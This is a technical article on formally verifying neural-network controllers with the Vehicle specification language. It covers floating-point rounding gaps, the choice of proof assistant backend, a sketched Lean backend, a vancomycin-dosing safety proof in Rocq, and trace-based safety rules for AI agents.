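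The main obstacle to this route is the size of the network, since Isabelle has to represent all of it. The route looks most realistic for small control networks. For the car, someone who wanted a fully checked proof could train a network with a few dozen nodes.

### Rounding

Even a fully checked certificate is usually about exact arithmetic, while the network in the car rounds after almost every operation. Roy and colleagues describe this mismatch as a well-known challenge for neural network verification. It is easy to underestimate, because rounding errors are normally tiny. Nothing in ψ guarantees that, however, as a deliberately bad network for the version of the car without scaling demonstrates:

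h = ReLU(q − 2p + 2³⁰)
N(p, q) = h − 2³⁰

In exact arithmetic the two large constants cancel and the output is q − 2p, the ideal correction. A verifier that treats the numbers as exact would correctly report that ψ holds, and a certificate would confirm it. But `float32`, the usual 32-bit format, stores only about seven significant digits, so neighbouring numbers near 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) are at least 64 apart. For readings in the permitted range, q − 2p is at most 9.75 in absolute value, so adding it to 2³⁰ and rounding gives 2³⁰ again. The deployed network therefore returns zero whatever the sensor reads, and a car with that controller can be off the road by the third step.

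Training is very unlikely to produce such constants. With ordinary parameters, the difference is small and matters only for a network that barely satisfies its specification.

The user can close the gap by verifying a slightly stronger property than the proof needs. Suppose an error analysis shows that rounding changes the network's output by at most 0.01 for readings in the permitted range. The user then verifies the network with a tolerance of 1.24 instead of 1.25. Let F be the function that the deployed program computes, rounding included. F is within 0.01 of the exact network, so F satisfies the original ψ. The human proof covers every function that satisfies ψ, so it applies to F unchanged. The user can include rounding of the sensor readings in the same calculation or count it as part of the sensor error of 0.25.

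Declaring the network's numbers as `float32` in the query is more direct. But Vehicle's only type for such numbers is `Real`, so the exported statement is still about real numbers, or rationals in Agda. The user would have to define the rounded network as a function on those numbers and show that the verifier's result applies to it.

The verifier's own calculations are a separate source of error. Verifiers use floating-point arithmetic for speed, so they can reach a wrong conclusion even about the exact network. Certificates do solve this problem, because a checker can redo the sums with fractions. Rounded multipliers may not cancel exactly, so the last line of the check might be 0.000001x0 ≤ −0.4375 instead of 0 ≤ −0.4375. The checker can still accept the certificate, because x0 is at least 0.09375, so the left-hand side is positive and the inequality is impossible.

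## Choosing a prover and adding a new one

A single export command moves a specification from one prover to another, but a user who switches from Agda to Rocq, for example, has to rewrite the proof of Φ from the beginning. It is therefore better to choose the prover before starting the system proof, based mainly on what its libraries contain.

### Which backends exist

A backend is the part of the compiler that writes code for one prover. When Daggitt and colleagues presented Vehicle in 2022, it had a backend only for Agda. They chose Agda because they knew it well, though the 2026 paper says it was never the best prover for physical systems. Agda was still the only finished backend in May 2025, when *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) reported a Rocq backend on a development branch. By March 2026,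 the project's README listed Agda, Rocq and Isabelle. Daggitt added Imandra to the list in his talk that June, and the paper published in August presents all four.

Vehicle 0.23 generated the Isabelle and Imandra files shown in the paper, but the manual for that version lists only Agda and Rocq as targets for the export command. The export page in the July 2026 edition still lists only those two options, though it has a section on the Isabelle backend further down. That page doesn't mention Imandra, but the manual's page on logic covers it. Anyone who needs Isabelle or Imandra should try the export with their own copy of Vehicle before planning a project around it. If the export fails, they can try the virtual machine published by Daggitt and colleagues, which contains Vehicle and the packages it needs.

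The same authors used each of the four backends to prove that the car never leaves the road, which is a serious test. Only the Rocq backend has also been used for a second, larger proof, about drug dosing.

### How much code a backend takes

Daggitt and colleagues counted the lines of code in each backend. The totals below include only new code, so they exclude Isabelle's tensor library, which Bentkamp had already written.

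| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 (already existed) | 1,055 |
| Other code in the prover | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Code in Vehicle's compiler | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| New code in total | 1,168 | 1,878 | 1,159 | 2,601 |
| Derivatives and limits in the libraries | no | yes | yes | no |
| Export can check the stored verdict | yes | yes | no | no |

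These programs are small, but we can't infer from their line counts how long they took to write, and the paper doesn't give the time. A line of Rocq in the tensor library may be a whole proof, while a line of Haskell in the compiler may only print a keyword.

The libraries also differ in scope. Agda's covers only the basics, while Rocq's is meant for MathComp users in general. For Imandra, the paper's text describes all 1,739 lines of prover code as the tensor library, so the boundary between the first two rows is imprecise.

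The compiler code is easier to compare because all four backends start from the same intermediate language. The Isabelle backend is the longest, probably because it has to print extra types, coercions and lemmas for tensor shapes.

The backends' developers made these counts, and they knew their provers well. Alessandro Bruni, who worked on the Rocq tensor library, also helped write MathComp Analysis, and Grant Passmore of the company Imandra wrote the Imandra backend. A newcomer will probably need longer. Most of what follows about each prover's strengths also comes from these developers.

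### What decides the choice

Agda and Imandra are not options if the physical system obeys differential equations, because of gaps in their libraries. For Imandra, the 2026 paper sketches how users might add exponentials and derivatives. They would define the exponential as a sequence of fractions with a known rate of convergence, so that every theorem about it would come with a calculation that Imandra could run. According to the paper, this is mostly an engineering job that Imandra's users can be expected to take on over time, so a project that needs an exponential now can't rely on it.

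Rocq has most of what such a project needs, including a theory of integration in MathComp Analysis. Other researchers have used Rocq to prove LaSalle's invariance principle, which is used to show that a system settles down, and to study an inverted pendulum. Daggitt and colleagues say the main gap is a general version of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees that a well-behaved differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state.

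Whether the gap matters depends on the system. In the drug-dosing proof, the concentration after each dose has an explicit formula, so the user never needs to show that a solution exists. Most mechanical systems have no such formula, so the user knows the motion only through its equation and has to prove or assume that some motion satisfies it. Isabelle's public archive of proofs already contains the theorem, along with a theory of how solutions depend on their starting state.

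According to Daggitt and colleagues, most formalisations of physical systems under software control are also in Isabelle, including several for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Researchers have also built the logic behind KeYmaera X inside Isabelle, Rocq and the prover PVS. A team that already has a model of its aircraft in one of these provers should probably stay there, because rebuilding the model would take far more work than an export saves. Connecting the model to the export still takes some work, because the exported ψ is about a function on tensors, while an existing model may describe the controller as a program in its own language. Daggitt and colleagues expect users to build on these models, but the published proofs that use Vehicle all start from new ones.

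Automation matters more for a discrete system, where the proof is mainly arithmetic. The induction step for the car needs only linear inequalities, which Rocq and Isabelle can prove automatically once the user supplies the right facts. In Agda, the user has to write out much more of the algebra. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean can also call SMT solvers, which are general-purpose automatic tools for solving formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and other theories.

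Imandra is particularly good at finding mistakes. Daggitt and colleagues describe its search as complete for counterexamples "in a precise sense", even for recursive functions and non-linear arithmetic. Roughly, the search will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but may never stop if there is none.

Suppose an engineer has written 1.5 instead of 1.25 as the tolerance in ψ, and can't get the induction to work. The engineer replaces the opaque controller with q − 2p + 1.4, a simple controller that meets the looser condition. With this controller the car can leave the road at the third step. The wind stays at zero for two steps while the sensor errors are 0.25 and −0.25, and a wind shift of 1 then puts the car at 3.15. Agda can confirm this by calculation, but only after somebody has thought of those sensor errors. Imandra can search for them, and Isabelle also has counterexample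 tools that try sample values or small finite models.

### Three typical projects

For a discrete controller like the car's, the best prover is usually whichever of the four the team already knows. If the team knows none of them, I would suggest Rocq, because its export can check the stored verdict and its real numbers will still work if the network later gains a tanh layer or the model becomes continuous.

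A continuous plant, meaning a physical system described by differential equations, needs Rocq or Isabelle. If the equations have a solution that can be written as a formula, Rocq is the safer choice because the drug-dosing proof is a pattern to follow. If they don't, or if someone has already modelled a similar system in Isabelle, Isabelle's libraries will probably save more time than Rocq's link to the verification cache.

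An industrial team that mainly wants counterexamples should try Imandra. Its modelling language is a subset of OCaml, so engineers can run their model as well as prove properties of it. Imandra's documentation describes a VS Code plugin, a command-line tool, and a server that Python programs can use. Daggitt and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs and Citi use Imandra in production, though for finance rather than machinery. The team would have to run `vehicle validate` from its own build script. If its model contains exponentials, it should choose another prover.

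### Adding a prover

A new backend has two required parts: a companion library in the prover, and a function in Vehicle's compiler that prints the specification as text that the prover can read. The 2026 paper gives the function's type:

```
compile : Spec DecidabilityBuiltin -> String
```

The function takes a specification in the intermediate language, with its conditions already sorted, and returns the text of a file. It goes through the declarations in order, printing each helper function as a definition, each network as a name with a type, and each property as an axiom, a lemma or an assumption. Inside a definition, it replaces each operation with its equivalent from the prover or the companion library.

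A macro or tactic that runs `vehicle validate` is optional. The Isabelle and Imandra backends show that a new prover doesn't need to be able to call external solvers, although the manual still says it must.

Daggitt estimated in his talk that a new backend takes 800 lines of "fairly formulaic" Haskell and 200 lines in the prover. His Haskell estimate agrees with the table. The 200 lines are realistic only if the prover already has tensors, as Isabelle did. Otherwise, the first version of the backend can be crude. Vehicle's first Rocq backend stored tensors as nested tuples and had no link to the cache. The manual warned that tensor arithmetic was awkward and advised users to state properties one index at a time. This was enough to start with, and a better tensor library came later.

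It makes sense to write the car's file by hand before writing any Haskell. If the file is enough to prove Φ, the design works, and the printing function should reproduce that file.

Vehicle's test suite stores the compiler's output for a collection of specifications and detects when a later change alters it. The suite doesn't check that the stored output is correct, so an error like the missing brackets in the car's Rocq file could keep passing. Anyone adding a prover should also load each output file in that prover and check its arithmetic there.

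### A sketch for Lean

Nobody appears to have built a Lean backend for Vehicle or published a plan for one. The 2026 paper mentions Lean as an example of a prover with dependent types, and Daggitt's talk includes it in a list of provers that could hold the system proof. The README and the manual don't list Lean.

Lean would still be a good candidate. Its main mathematical library, Mathlib, includes real analysis and the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. For discrete systems, Vin, Miller and Fremont (2025) have written LeanLTL, a library for stating properties such as "at every step, the car is on the road". Zucker shows in *lean smt* that generating Lean from another program is also practical, and he finds it more attractive now that Lean has `grind`, an automatic tactic.

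For the car, the exported file might look like this:

```
import Mathlib

abbrev Readings := Fin 2 → ℝ
abbrev Change   := Fin 1 → ℝ

noncomputable def scale (r : Readings) : Readings :=
  fun i => (r i + 4) / 8

def plausible (r : Readings) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, -3.25 ≤ r i ∧ r i ≤ 3.25

def steersBack (f : Readings → Change) (r : Readings) : Prop :=
  -1.25 < f (scale r) 0 + 2 * r 0 - r 1 ∧
  f (scale r) 0 + 2 * r 0 - r 1 < 1.25

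structure Spec where
  controller : Readings → Change
  safe : ∀ r, plausible r → steersBack controller r
```

Here, a one-dimensional tensor is a function from positions to numbers, so `r 0` is the current reading. `scale` is marked `noncomputable` so that Lean doesn't try to generate a program from it, because Lean has no general way to run division on real numbers.

The last definition is the important one. A `Spec` consists of a controller and a proof that the controller satisfies ψ. Any theorem that takes a `Spec` as an argument therefore holds for every such controller, as it would in an Isabelle locale, and the file contains no axioms. The user can now prove the central step of the induction:

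```
theorem nextPosition (S : Spec) (r : Readings) (a b d : ℝ)
    (hr : plausible r) (ha : |a| ≤ 0.25)
    (hb : |b| ≤ 0.25) (hd : |d| ≤ 1) :
    |S.controller (scale r) 0 + 2 * r 0 - r 1
      + a - 2 * b + d| ≤ 3 := by
  obtain ⟨h1, h2⟩ := S.safe r hr
  obtain ⟨a1, a2⟩ := abs_le.mp ha
  obtain ⟨b1, b2⟩ := abs_le.mp hb
  obtain ⟨d1, d2⟩ := abs_le.mp hd
  exact abs_le.mpr ⟨by linarith, by linarith⟩
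```

The long expression is the formula for the car's next position, with sensor errors a and b and wind shift d. The `obtain` lines apply ψ and split each limit on an absolute value into two inequalities. The tactic `linarith` then searches for multiples of these inequalities whose sum gives the result.

To apply the theorem to the trained network, the user needs a `Spec` for it, which has to come from Marabou's verdict. Lean tactics can run other programs, so the companion library could include a tactic that calls `vehicle validate` and, if the check succeeds, adds ψ for this network as an axiom. The tactic should add exactly that statement under its own name, so that Lean's command `#print axioms` shows which verdicts a theorem depends on. If it relied on a general axiom that proves any statement, a user could use that axiom to prove 0 = 1. As with Agda and Rocq, the build script would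 have to recheck the file whenever the network changes.

A complete backend must also support tensors with several dimensions for images, perhaps using Mathlib's `Holor`, and its printing function must handle `if` conditions and tensors with an empty shape. Agda's backend is the closest model because Agda and Lean both have dependent types, so a first version might be about 1,200 lines, like Agda's.

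Copying the twenty lines by hand is quicker for a single specification, but someone then has to compare the Lean file with the Vehicle file every time ψ changes. Vehicle is meant to avoid such manual checks.

Lean users can also define networks inside Lean. *TORCHLEAN* (2026) describes this approach, which uses the same semantics for running and verifying a network. A Vehicle backend would keep the network outside Lean.

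### CAISAR and Why3

Michele Alberti, François Bobot and colleagues develop CAISAR, a language similar to Vehicle that compiles high-level specifications of networks into queries for a range of verifiers. Judging by the title of their 2025 paper, they aim to extend the reach of specification and verification for machine learning. Daggitt and colleagues write that CAISAR "has no capacity for building ITP backends", and conclude that it doesn't help with proofs about whole systems.

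That claim may be too strong, because CAISAR builds on Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. Why3 turns a claim about a program into logical formulas and sends them to automatic solvers. When the solvers fail, Why3 can export a formula as a file for Rocq, Isabelle or PVS, where a person completes the proof.

Applying this export directly to a network's specification wouldn't help. The user would have to prove ψ(N) in Rocq, but the system proof needs ψ as an already established fact.

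A user could get that by hand in Why3. They would declare the controller as a function without a definition, state ψ as an axiom about it, and model the car as a loop in Why3's programming language. The one-state invariant from the derivation of ψ would serve as the loop invariant. The arithmetic is linear, so the automatic solvers might well finish the proof. If they didn't, Why3 could export the remaining formulas to Rocq with ψ among the assumptions.

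A user can therefore get from a network's specification to a system proof with Why3, but has to put the steps together. Nothing in Why3's exports would link the axiom to the verifier's result or show that someone had retrained the network. The user would also have to check that the axiom and CAISAR's query express the same condition, unless CAISAR can produce both from one definition. A team that already uses Why3 could reasonably try this with a small controller before learning another tool.

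## Completing the system proof: a drug-dosing controller

Only one published proof that uses a Vehicle export involves calculus. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) described it in June, and Daggitt and colleagues included a shorter account in their August paper. The proof concerns a device that gives a patient vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. At regular intervals, a neural network receives five measurements (the drug's concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and chooses the next dose. The system theorem Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a fixed limit, however many doses the device gives.

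### Concentration after one dose and after many

The proof uses a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. A swallowed dose passes into the blood at a rate proportional to the amount still in the gut, and the body removes it at a rate proportional to its concentration in the blood. At time t after a dose D, the concentration is

C(D, t) = D·ka / (V(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

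where ka is the absorption rate, ke is the elimination rate and V is the volume. The two rates must differ, or the formula divides by zero. The concentration rises from zero to a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke)

The exported Rocq file describes a patient with ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5 and V = 10, and sets the limit at 30. The concentration therefore peaks at time ln(4.5/3.5), or about 0.251, and each unit of dose raises that peak by 0.45 × (0.41495 − 0.32274), or about 0.0415.

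The device gives a dose every `ttd` units of time ("time to dose"), so the total concentration is a sum over doses:

total(t) = Σ max(0, C(Dᵢ, t − i·ttd))

For times before a dose, the formula for C gives a negative number, which the maximum replaces with zero. This works only if no dose is negative, because a negative dose would reverse the sign and add to C before the device gave it. The proof therefore also needs the network's output to be at least zero.

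Both papers call this sum an over-approximation, on the grounds that the body eliminates the drug faster when the total is higher. This appears to be a mistake, because elimination in this model is proportional to concentration. The effects of separate doses therefore add up exactly, and the sum includes no safety margin.

### From the limit to ψ

The proof assumes that `ttd` is at least t*, so that each dose has reached its peak before the device gives the next one. Suppose the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose. The contributions of all earlier doses can only fall from then on, so together they never again exceed c. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The patient is therefore safe until the next decision if

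c + C(N(x), t*) ≤ 30

for every permitted set of measurements x with concentration c. This is ψ. It contains exponentials and a logarithm, but once the patient's constants are filled in, these are just numbers, and the condition becomes c + 0.0415·N(x) ≤ 30. It is linear, as Marabou requires. At a concentration of 20, the largest permitted dose is 10/0.041495, or about 241. With no drug in the blood it is about 723, and at exactly 30 only a dose of zero is safe.

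The proof in Rocq holds for any positive ka and ke that differ, but Marabou needs specific values, so each new patient requires another run. This may be avoidable, because a patient's rates and volume affect ψ only through the peak per unit of dose. Since doses are never negative, a network that satisfies ψ for one value of this peak also satisfies it for every smaller value. Although neither paper does this, a hospital could therefore verify the network once, for the patient with the highest peak per unit of dose, and prove a short lemma to cover the others.

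### Replacing the exponentials with fractions

The specification can't contain the two exponentials, so it uses a fraction just below and just above each one, and it has to combine them in the direction that overestimates the concentration. Let `y` be N(x)·ka / (V(ka − ke)), the part of the formula in front of the exponentials. The specification adds `y` times a difference of two fractions to c and requires the result to be below 30. An `if` selects the difference:

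- If ka is smaller than ke, it is the lower fraction for e^(−ke·t\*) minus the upper fraction for e^(−ka·t\*).
- Otherwise, it is the upper fraction for e^(−ke·t\*) minus the lower fraction for e^(−ka·t\*).

For the patient above, ka is larger than ke, so `y` is positive and the specification must use the largest possible difference between the exponentials, which is 0.415 − 0.3227 = 0.0923. Each unit of dose then adds at most 0.45 × 0.0923 = 0.041535 to the total. At a concentration of 20, using the fractions lowers the largest allowed dose only slightly, from 241.0 to 240.8. If ka were smaller than ke, `y` would be negative, and the smallest difference would give the highest total.

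Vehicle uses the four fractions without checking them. They are checked in Rocq by CoqInterval, which calculates with intervals guaranteed to contain the exact value. For example, ln(4.5/3.5) lies between 0.25131 and 0.25132. Multiplying by −3.5 and taking the exponential gives an interval from 0.41494 to 0.41496, which is inside the file's limits of 0.4149 and 0.415. Rocq checks these steps, so the bounds are proved.

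This check would also catch a dangerous mix-up. Suppose someone ran the `vehicle verify` command as Daggitt and colleagues printed it, with the two rates swapped, but used the fractions from the exported file. The specification would take the first branch, where each unit of dose counts as −0.35 × 0.0921, or about −0.032. Every dose would seem to lower the concentration, so Marabou would accept a network whatever dose it prescribed. The proof about the fractions would then fail in Rocq, because e^(−4.5 × 0.2513) is about 0.3227, below the file's lower bound of 0.4149.

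A little algebra would reduce the four fractions to one. At the peak, ka·e^(−ka·t\*) equals ke·e^(−ke·t\*), and substituting this into the formula for C reduces the peak to D·e^(−ke·t\*)/V. The specification would then need only an upper bound for the one remaining exponential, and no `if`. With the bound of 0.415, it would count each unit of dose as 0.0415, which is slightly closer to the true value than 0.041535.

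### The induction in Rocq

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. With one dose, the concentration never exceeds that dose's peak, which ψ implies is within the limit. For the inductive step, we assume the theorem holds for the doses so far and that the device gives another at time T.

- Up to time T, the new dose contributes nothing, so the total is within the limit by assumption.
- After time T, the earlier doses contribute at most c, their total at time T. By assumption c is between 0 and 30, so ψ applies to it. The new dose was chosen at concentration c, so c plus its peak is at most 30.

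Most of the proof work is in the second case. In Rocq, "past its peak, so falling" is a statement about a derivative, but the total has no derivative at the moments when a new dose begins to count, because the maximum switches from zero to a rising curve. The proof has to treat these moments separately. MathComp Analysis, MathComp's real analysis library, had no suitable lemma about the derivative of a maximum, so Daggitt and colleagues proved one for points where the two functions are continuous and unequal. The library's maintainers have since added it.

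The script has about 1,200 lines and refers to about 200 different library items. Roughly 100 are lemmas about algebra and order from MathComp, about 65 concern derivatives, limits, exponentials and logarithms, and about 15 concern tensors. The script calls CoqInterval only 10 times, and calls `lra`, an automatic tactic for linear arithmetic, 25 times.

The printed theorem is narrower than the description of the device. The patient may start with some drug already in the blood, and the network uses this initial concentration to choose the first dose, but the theorem's sum includes only doses that the device gave. If the patient starts at 20, those 20 units are missing from the total that the theorem bounds. Adding a term for the starting amount, initial·e^(−ke·t), easily repairs this. The term only decreases over time, so the same induction works with the same ψ.

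The theorem also treats the dose as a function of concentration alone, which the user obtains by fixing the network's other four inputs, so it covers only a patient whose temperature and white cell count never change. Sirman and colleagues reply that these measurements don't affect the concentration. Since ψ also holds for every permitted combination of inputs, the argument still works if the measurements change from dose to dose. Proving that in Rocq would require a theorem with a separate function for each dose, all satisfying ψ.

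### Whether the exported properties imply the hypothesis

The induction needs two facts about the network. One is that doses are at least zero. The other is ψ, which the Rocq proof assumes under the name `safe`: for every concentration from 0 to the limit, that concentration plus the peak of the dose the network chooses there is at most the limit. The exported file doesn't contain this statement. It has three axioms, with these requirements for the patient above:

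| Axiom | Concentration c | Requirement on the dose |
|---|---|---|
| `safeFar` | 0 to 29.7 | c + 0.041535·N(x) < 30 |
| `safeNear` | 29.7 to 30 | N(x) < 0.001 |
| `nonNeg` | 0 to 30 | N(x) > 0 |

The difference comes from Marabou, which can't handle strict inequalities. To verify "at most 30", it should search for a total above 30, but it can only search for a total of at least 30. Sirman and colleagues call this replacement unsound, but for a property that begins with `forall` it can cause only false alarms, because the verifier has to rule out more cases than necessary. Here a false alarm is certain, because at a concentration of 30 even a dose of zero gives a total of 30. They therefore stopped the main property at 99% of the limit and wrote a separate property for the rest.

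`nonNeg` has the same problem. The network's last layer is a ReLU, so its output can be exactly zero, and Marabou would report that as a violation of "at least zero". The property therefore requires a positive dose, and Sirman and colleagues add a small positive offset to the network when they export it.

These changes break the connection to the proof when the concentration is exactly 30. `nonNeg` makes the dose positive, so the new peak takes the total above 30, but `safe` requires the total to be at most 30. The exported axioms therefore contradict `safe` for the raw output of the network. The excess is at most 0.001 × 0.0415, or about 0.00004, but any excess violates `safe`. Retraining can't help, because no network with strictly positive outputs satisfies `safe` at this concentration.

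Sirman and colleagues resolve this in their appendix by treating any output below 0.001 as zero. Let f be the network's output after this rounding. Between 29.7 and 30, f is zero and the total does not change. Below 29.7, f is either zero or the network's unrounded output, which `safeFar` covers. In both ranges f is at least zero, so it satisfies both hypotheses, even though the unrounded output does not.

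They report that their Rocq files contain a proof that `safeFar` and `safeNear` imply `safe`. The papers don't print this lemma or the definition that does the rounding, and the `n_doses` function they print passes the network's output on unchanged. The text therefore confirms the convention, but readers have to check the lemma in the Rocq files, where they should also look at which function replaces `network` when the theorem is applied. If that function includes the rounding, the theorem is about the network and the rounding together, so the pump's software must round in the same way.

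For the patient in the exported file, the excess would probably never occur after the first dose. With `ttd` set to 2, the concentration from the largest permitted dose falls below 0.3 by the next dose. In a patient who eliminates the drug slowly, the concentration could still be near the limit at that point.

The exported file also differs from the published specification in how it scales the measurements. In the specification, Sirman and colleagues subtract a mean from each measurement and divide by a standard deviation before applying the network `pk`, and they call the combination `normpk`. In the exported file, `normpk x` is just `pk x`. Perhaps a later version moved the scaling into the network file, but they don't explain the difference. The system proof isn't affected if it refers only to `normpk`. But a reader who takes `pk` to be the network in the ONNX file needs to know which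 version Marabou checked.

### What the theorem covers in a patient

The network is small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes and about 9,000 parameters. Its training data came from 50 simulated patients whom a rule-based controller dosed every 12 hours for 24 days. Sirman and colleagues built it to show that a network can satisfy ψ, and did not evaluate how well it doses. Satisfying Φ would not show that the network doses well, because Φ has no lower limit. A network that always returned 0.0005 would satisfy all three axioms, but its dose would always round to zero.

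The constants are also illustrative. The exported file has no units, but if two units of time are the 12 hours between doses, the body removes half of the drug in about 1.2 hours, compared with several hours in adults with healthy kidneys. Sirman and colleagues state concentrations in millimoles per litre, which would make a limit of 30 about 43 grams per litre. EMCrit, a critical-care blog, gives a conventional target of 15–20 milligrams per litre just before a dose, so the intended unit is presumably milligrams per litre. The proof is the same in any consistent units.

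The model's structure matters more, because it describes a drug taken by mouth, but patients with severe infections usually receive vancomycin through a vein because the gut absorbs it poorly. The vancomycin model in OpenModelica, an open-source simulation tool, uses intravenous doses and two compartments. The main argument would probably still hold with this change. After a quick injection, the concentration in the blood starts at its peak and only falls, so only the peak value in ψ would need to change. Sirman and colleagues hope to extend their method to any system whose response has a global peak, but that condition alone is too weak. Some drugs pass from the liver back into the gut and produce a second, smaller peak, so the concentration from an earlier dose could rise again after the device has given the next one.

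The proof also assumes that the patient's constants are known and stay the same. This is a serious assumption because the drug can damage the kidneys, which remove it. If ke fell from 3.5 to 1.75, each unit of dose would add 0.0548 at its peak. A dose of 241 would then raise a concentration of 20 to 33.2, although the network had passed verification with the old value. One precaution is to verify the network with the slowest elimination that doctors consider possible, and to stop the device if tests suggest anything slower.

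Unlike the car, this device has a perfect sensor. If the concentration reading could be wrong by up to 1, the user could lower the limit in `safeFar` from 30 to 29 and make `safeNear` cover readings from just below 29 up to 31. The true total would then stay within 30.

Recovery can also take a patient outside the verified range. ψ covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, but healthy adults often have counts of 5,000 or 6,000. When a patient's count falls that low, the network's output is unverified. The pump's software could raise the reading to 7,500 before passing it to the network, just as the training simulation kept values within fixed limits. The system model would have to include that step.

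Clinicians care about more than limiting the peak concentration. EMCrit argues that total exposure over time is a better predictor of which patients will respond than the level just before a dose. A theorem about total exposure would need a bound on the integral of the concentration, which looks feasible because MathComp Analysis has a theory of integration. It would also need a different Φ and probably a different ψ.

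### The same split in KeYmaera X

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) had already divided a safety proof in this way in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They used KeYmaera X, a prover for a logic whose formulas can state that a property holds after every possible run of a program that mixes decisions with differential equations. Their method starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are permitted in each state without choosing between them. KeYmaera X proves that every controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system safe forever. The envelope then becomes ψ, so any network that satisfies ψ has the same safety guarantee. They demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance, and Prebet and colleagues later applied this style of proof to highway driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera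 X* (2025).

This approach doesn't need a formula for the system's motion, because KeYmaera X can reason from the differential equations directly. The dosing problem shows how much that can simplify. Let g be the amount of drug still in the gut. The model's equations are

g′ = −ka·g and c′ = ka·g/V − ke·c

where a prime now means the rate of change. Adding the second to the first divided by V gives (c + g/V)′ = −ke·c, which is never positive. The quantity c + g/V therefore never rises between doses, and the patient is safe if every new dose keeps it at or below 30. This proof has no exponentials, no peak and no minimum time between doses. The price is caution, because it treats the whole dose as if it reached the blood at once. At a concentration of 20 with an empty gut, it permits a dose of 100 instead of 241. The software would also have to keep track of g, which nobody can measure directly.

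Teuber and colleagues verify their networks with NCubeV, which accepts polynomial constraints. Such constraints would be useful for dosing too. In the simulation behind the training data, the volume V depends on the patient's age and weight, but ψ has to treat V as a constant to stay linear. If V were proportional to weight, multiplying ψ by the weight would introduce a product of two inputs, concentration and weight. Marabou can't handle such a product, but a polynomial verifier could in principle cover patients of every weight in one run.

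The two halves of their proof are joined on paper, so someone has to compare the formula proved in KeYmaera X with the one given to NCubeV. The Rocq proof also needs a connecting step, because `safeFar`, `safeNear` and `nonNeg` are not the hypothesis that the induction uses. But that step is a lemma, so Rocq would reject an attempt to prove it without the rounding. A person comparing two formulas on paper could easily miss an excess of 0.00004.

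## Translating specifications of AI agents

In the examples so far, ψ relates one input of a network to one output, and the system proof extends this to a whole run. An AI agent chooses a series of actions, and whether an action is acceptable can depend on what came before it. For example, an assistant that pays invoices might have the rule "no payment above 100 without prior approval". A condition on single payments can't express this rule, which permits a payment of 500 after an approval but forbids it before one. If a language model chooses the payments, there is also no practical query for a verifier, because nobody knows how to write "approval" as a constraint on the model's input tensors.

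### Rules about traces

A specification of an agent refers to states, actions and traces. A state holds the facts that matter at one moment, here whether anyone has approved a payment. An action, such as a payment, is an event that may change the state. A trace is the ordered record of a run. The trace "approve, pay 500, pay 20" follows the rule, and "pay 500, approve" breaks it.

The rule is then a predicate on traces. In Lean it could look like this, together with a small checker that enforces it:

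```
inductive Event where
  | approve
  | pay (amount : Nat)

def Safe (t : List Event) : Prop :=
  ∀ before n after, t = before ++ Event.pay n :: after →
    n > 100 → Event.approve ∈ before

def run (approved : Bool) : List Event → List Event
  | [] => []
  | .approve :: rest => .approve :: run true rest
  | .pay n :: rest =>
      if approved || decide (n ≤ 100)
      then .pay n :: run approved rest
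      else run approved rest
```

`Safe` requires an approval somewhere before every payment above 100. The checker `run` has two states, "approved" and "not approved". It takes the requested events in order and returns the ones that take effect, dropping any large payment that arrives in the "not approved" state. The theorem to prove is

`∀ requests, Safe (run false requests)`

Induction on the list works if we prove a slightly stronger claim, that every large payment in the output either has an approval before it or comes from a run that started in the "approved" state. An empty list contains no payments. If the list begins with an approval, that approval comes before everything else in the output. If it begins with a large payment that goes through, the checker must have started in the "approved" state. Payments never change the state, so the claim about the rest of the list carries over.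 A run that starts with `false` does not start in the "approved" state, so every large payment in its output has an approval before it, as `Safe` requires.

This theorem holds for every list of requests, so proving it requires no information about the agent. In the car's proof the network had to satisfy ψ, whereas here the checker makes any agent safe. But a checker that blocked every request would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't imply that the assistant ever pays a bill. The protection also depends on every payment going through `run` and every approval coming from a person. If the agent can insert `approve` into the list itself, the theorem is still true but offers no protection.

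### Agent programs in Isabelle/HOL

A prover can represent a hand-programmed agent itself. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced GOAL, a language for agents with explicit goals, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), Jensen formalised a framework in Isabelle/HOL for proving properties of such agents.

The state of a GOAL agent is a pair of lists of formulas, its beliefs and its goals. The beliefs must be consistent, and each goal must be possible and, according to the beliefs, not yet achieved. Isabelle's types can't express these conditions, so a separate predicate does, as with tensor shapes. Each action has a condition under which the agent may perform it. A trace is an infinite sequence of states and actions, in which an action whose condition fails leaves the state unchanged. The agent's meaning is the set of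 its fair traces, in which every action gets a turn infinitely often.

The user describes each action with Hoare triples. The triple {φ} a {ψ} means that if φ holds before action a, then ψ holds after it. For example, if the agent believes it is next to a block and doesn't believe it is holding one, then after `pick-up` it believes it is holding one. No agent can satisfy a contradictory set of triples, so the user must first prove that the triples are consistent, just as one would prove that some simple function satisfies a neural network's specification.

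Jensen then reduces claims about infinite traces to claims about single actions. "φ stays true unless ψ becomes true" holds on every trace exactly when each action, started with φ true and ψ false, leaves at least one of them true. This is the same induction as in the car example. To show that ψ eventually becomes true, the user also needs one action that always makes ψ true, and fairness guarantees that this action gets a turn. Jensen (2021) points out in *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* that the operator for this resembles one in UNITY, an older framework for parallel programs that is also available in Isabelle.

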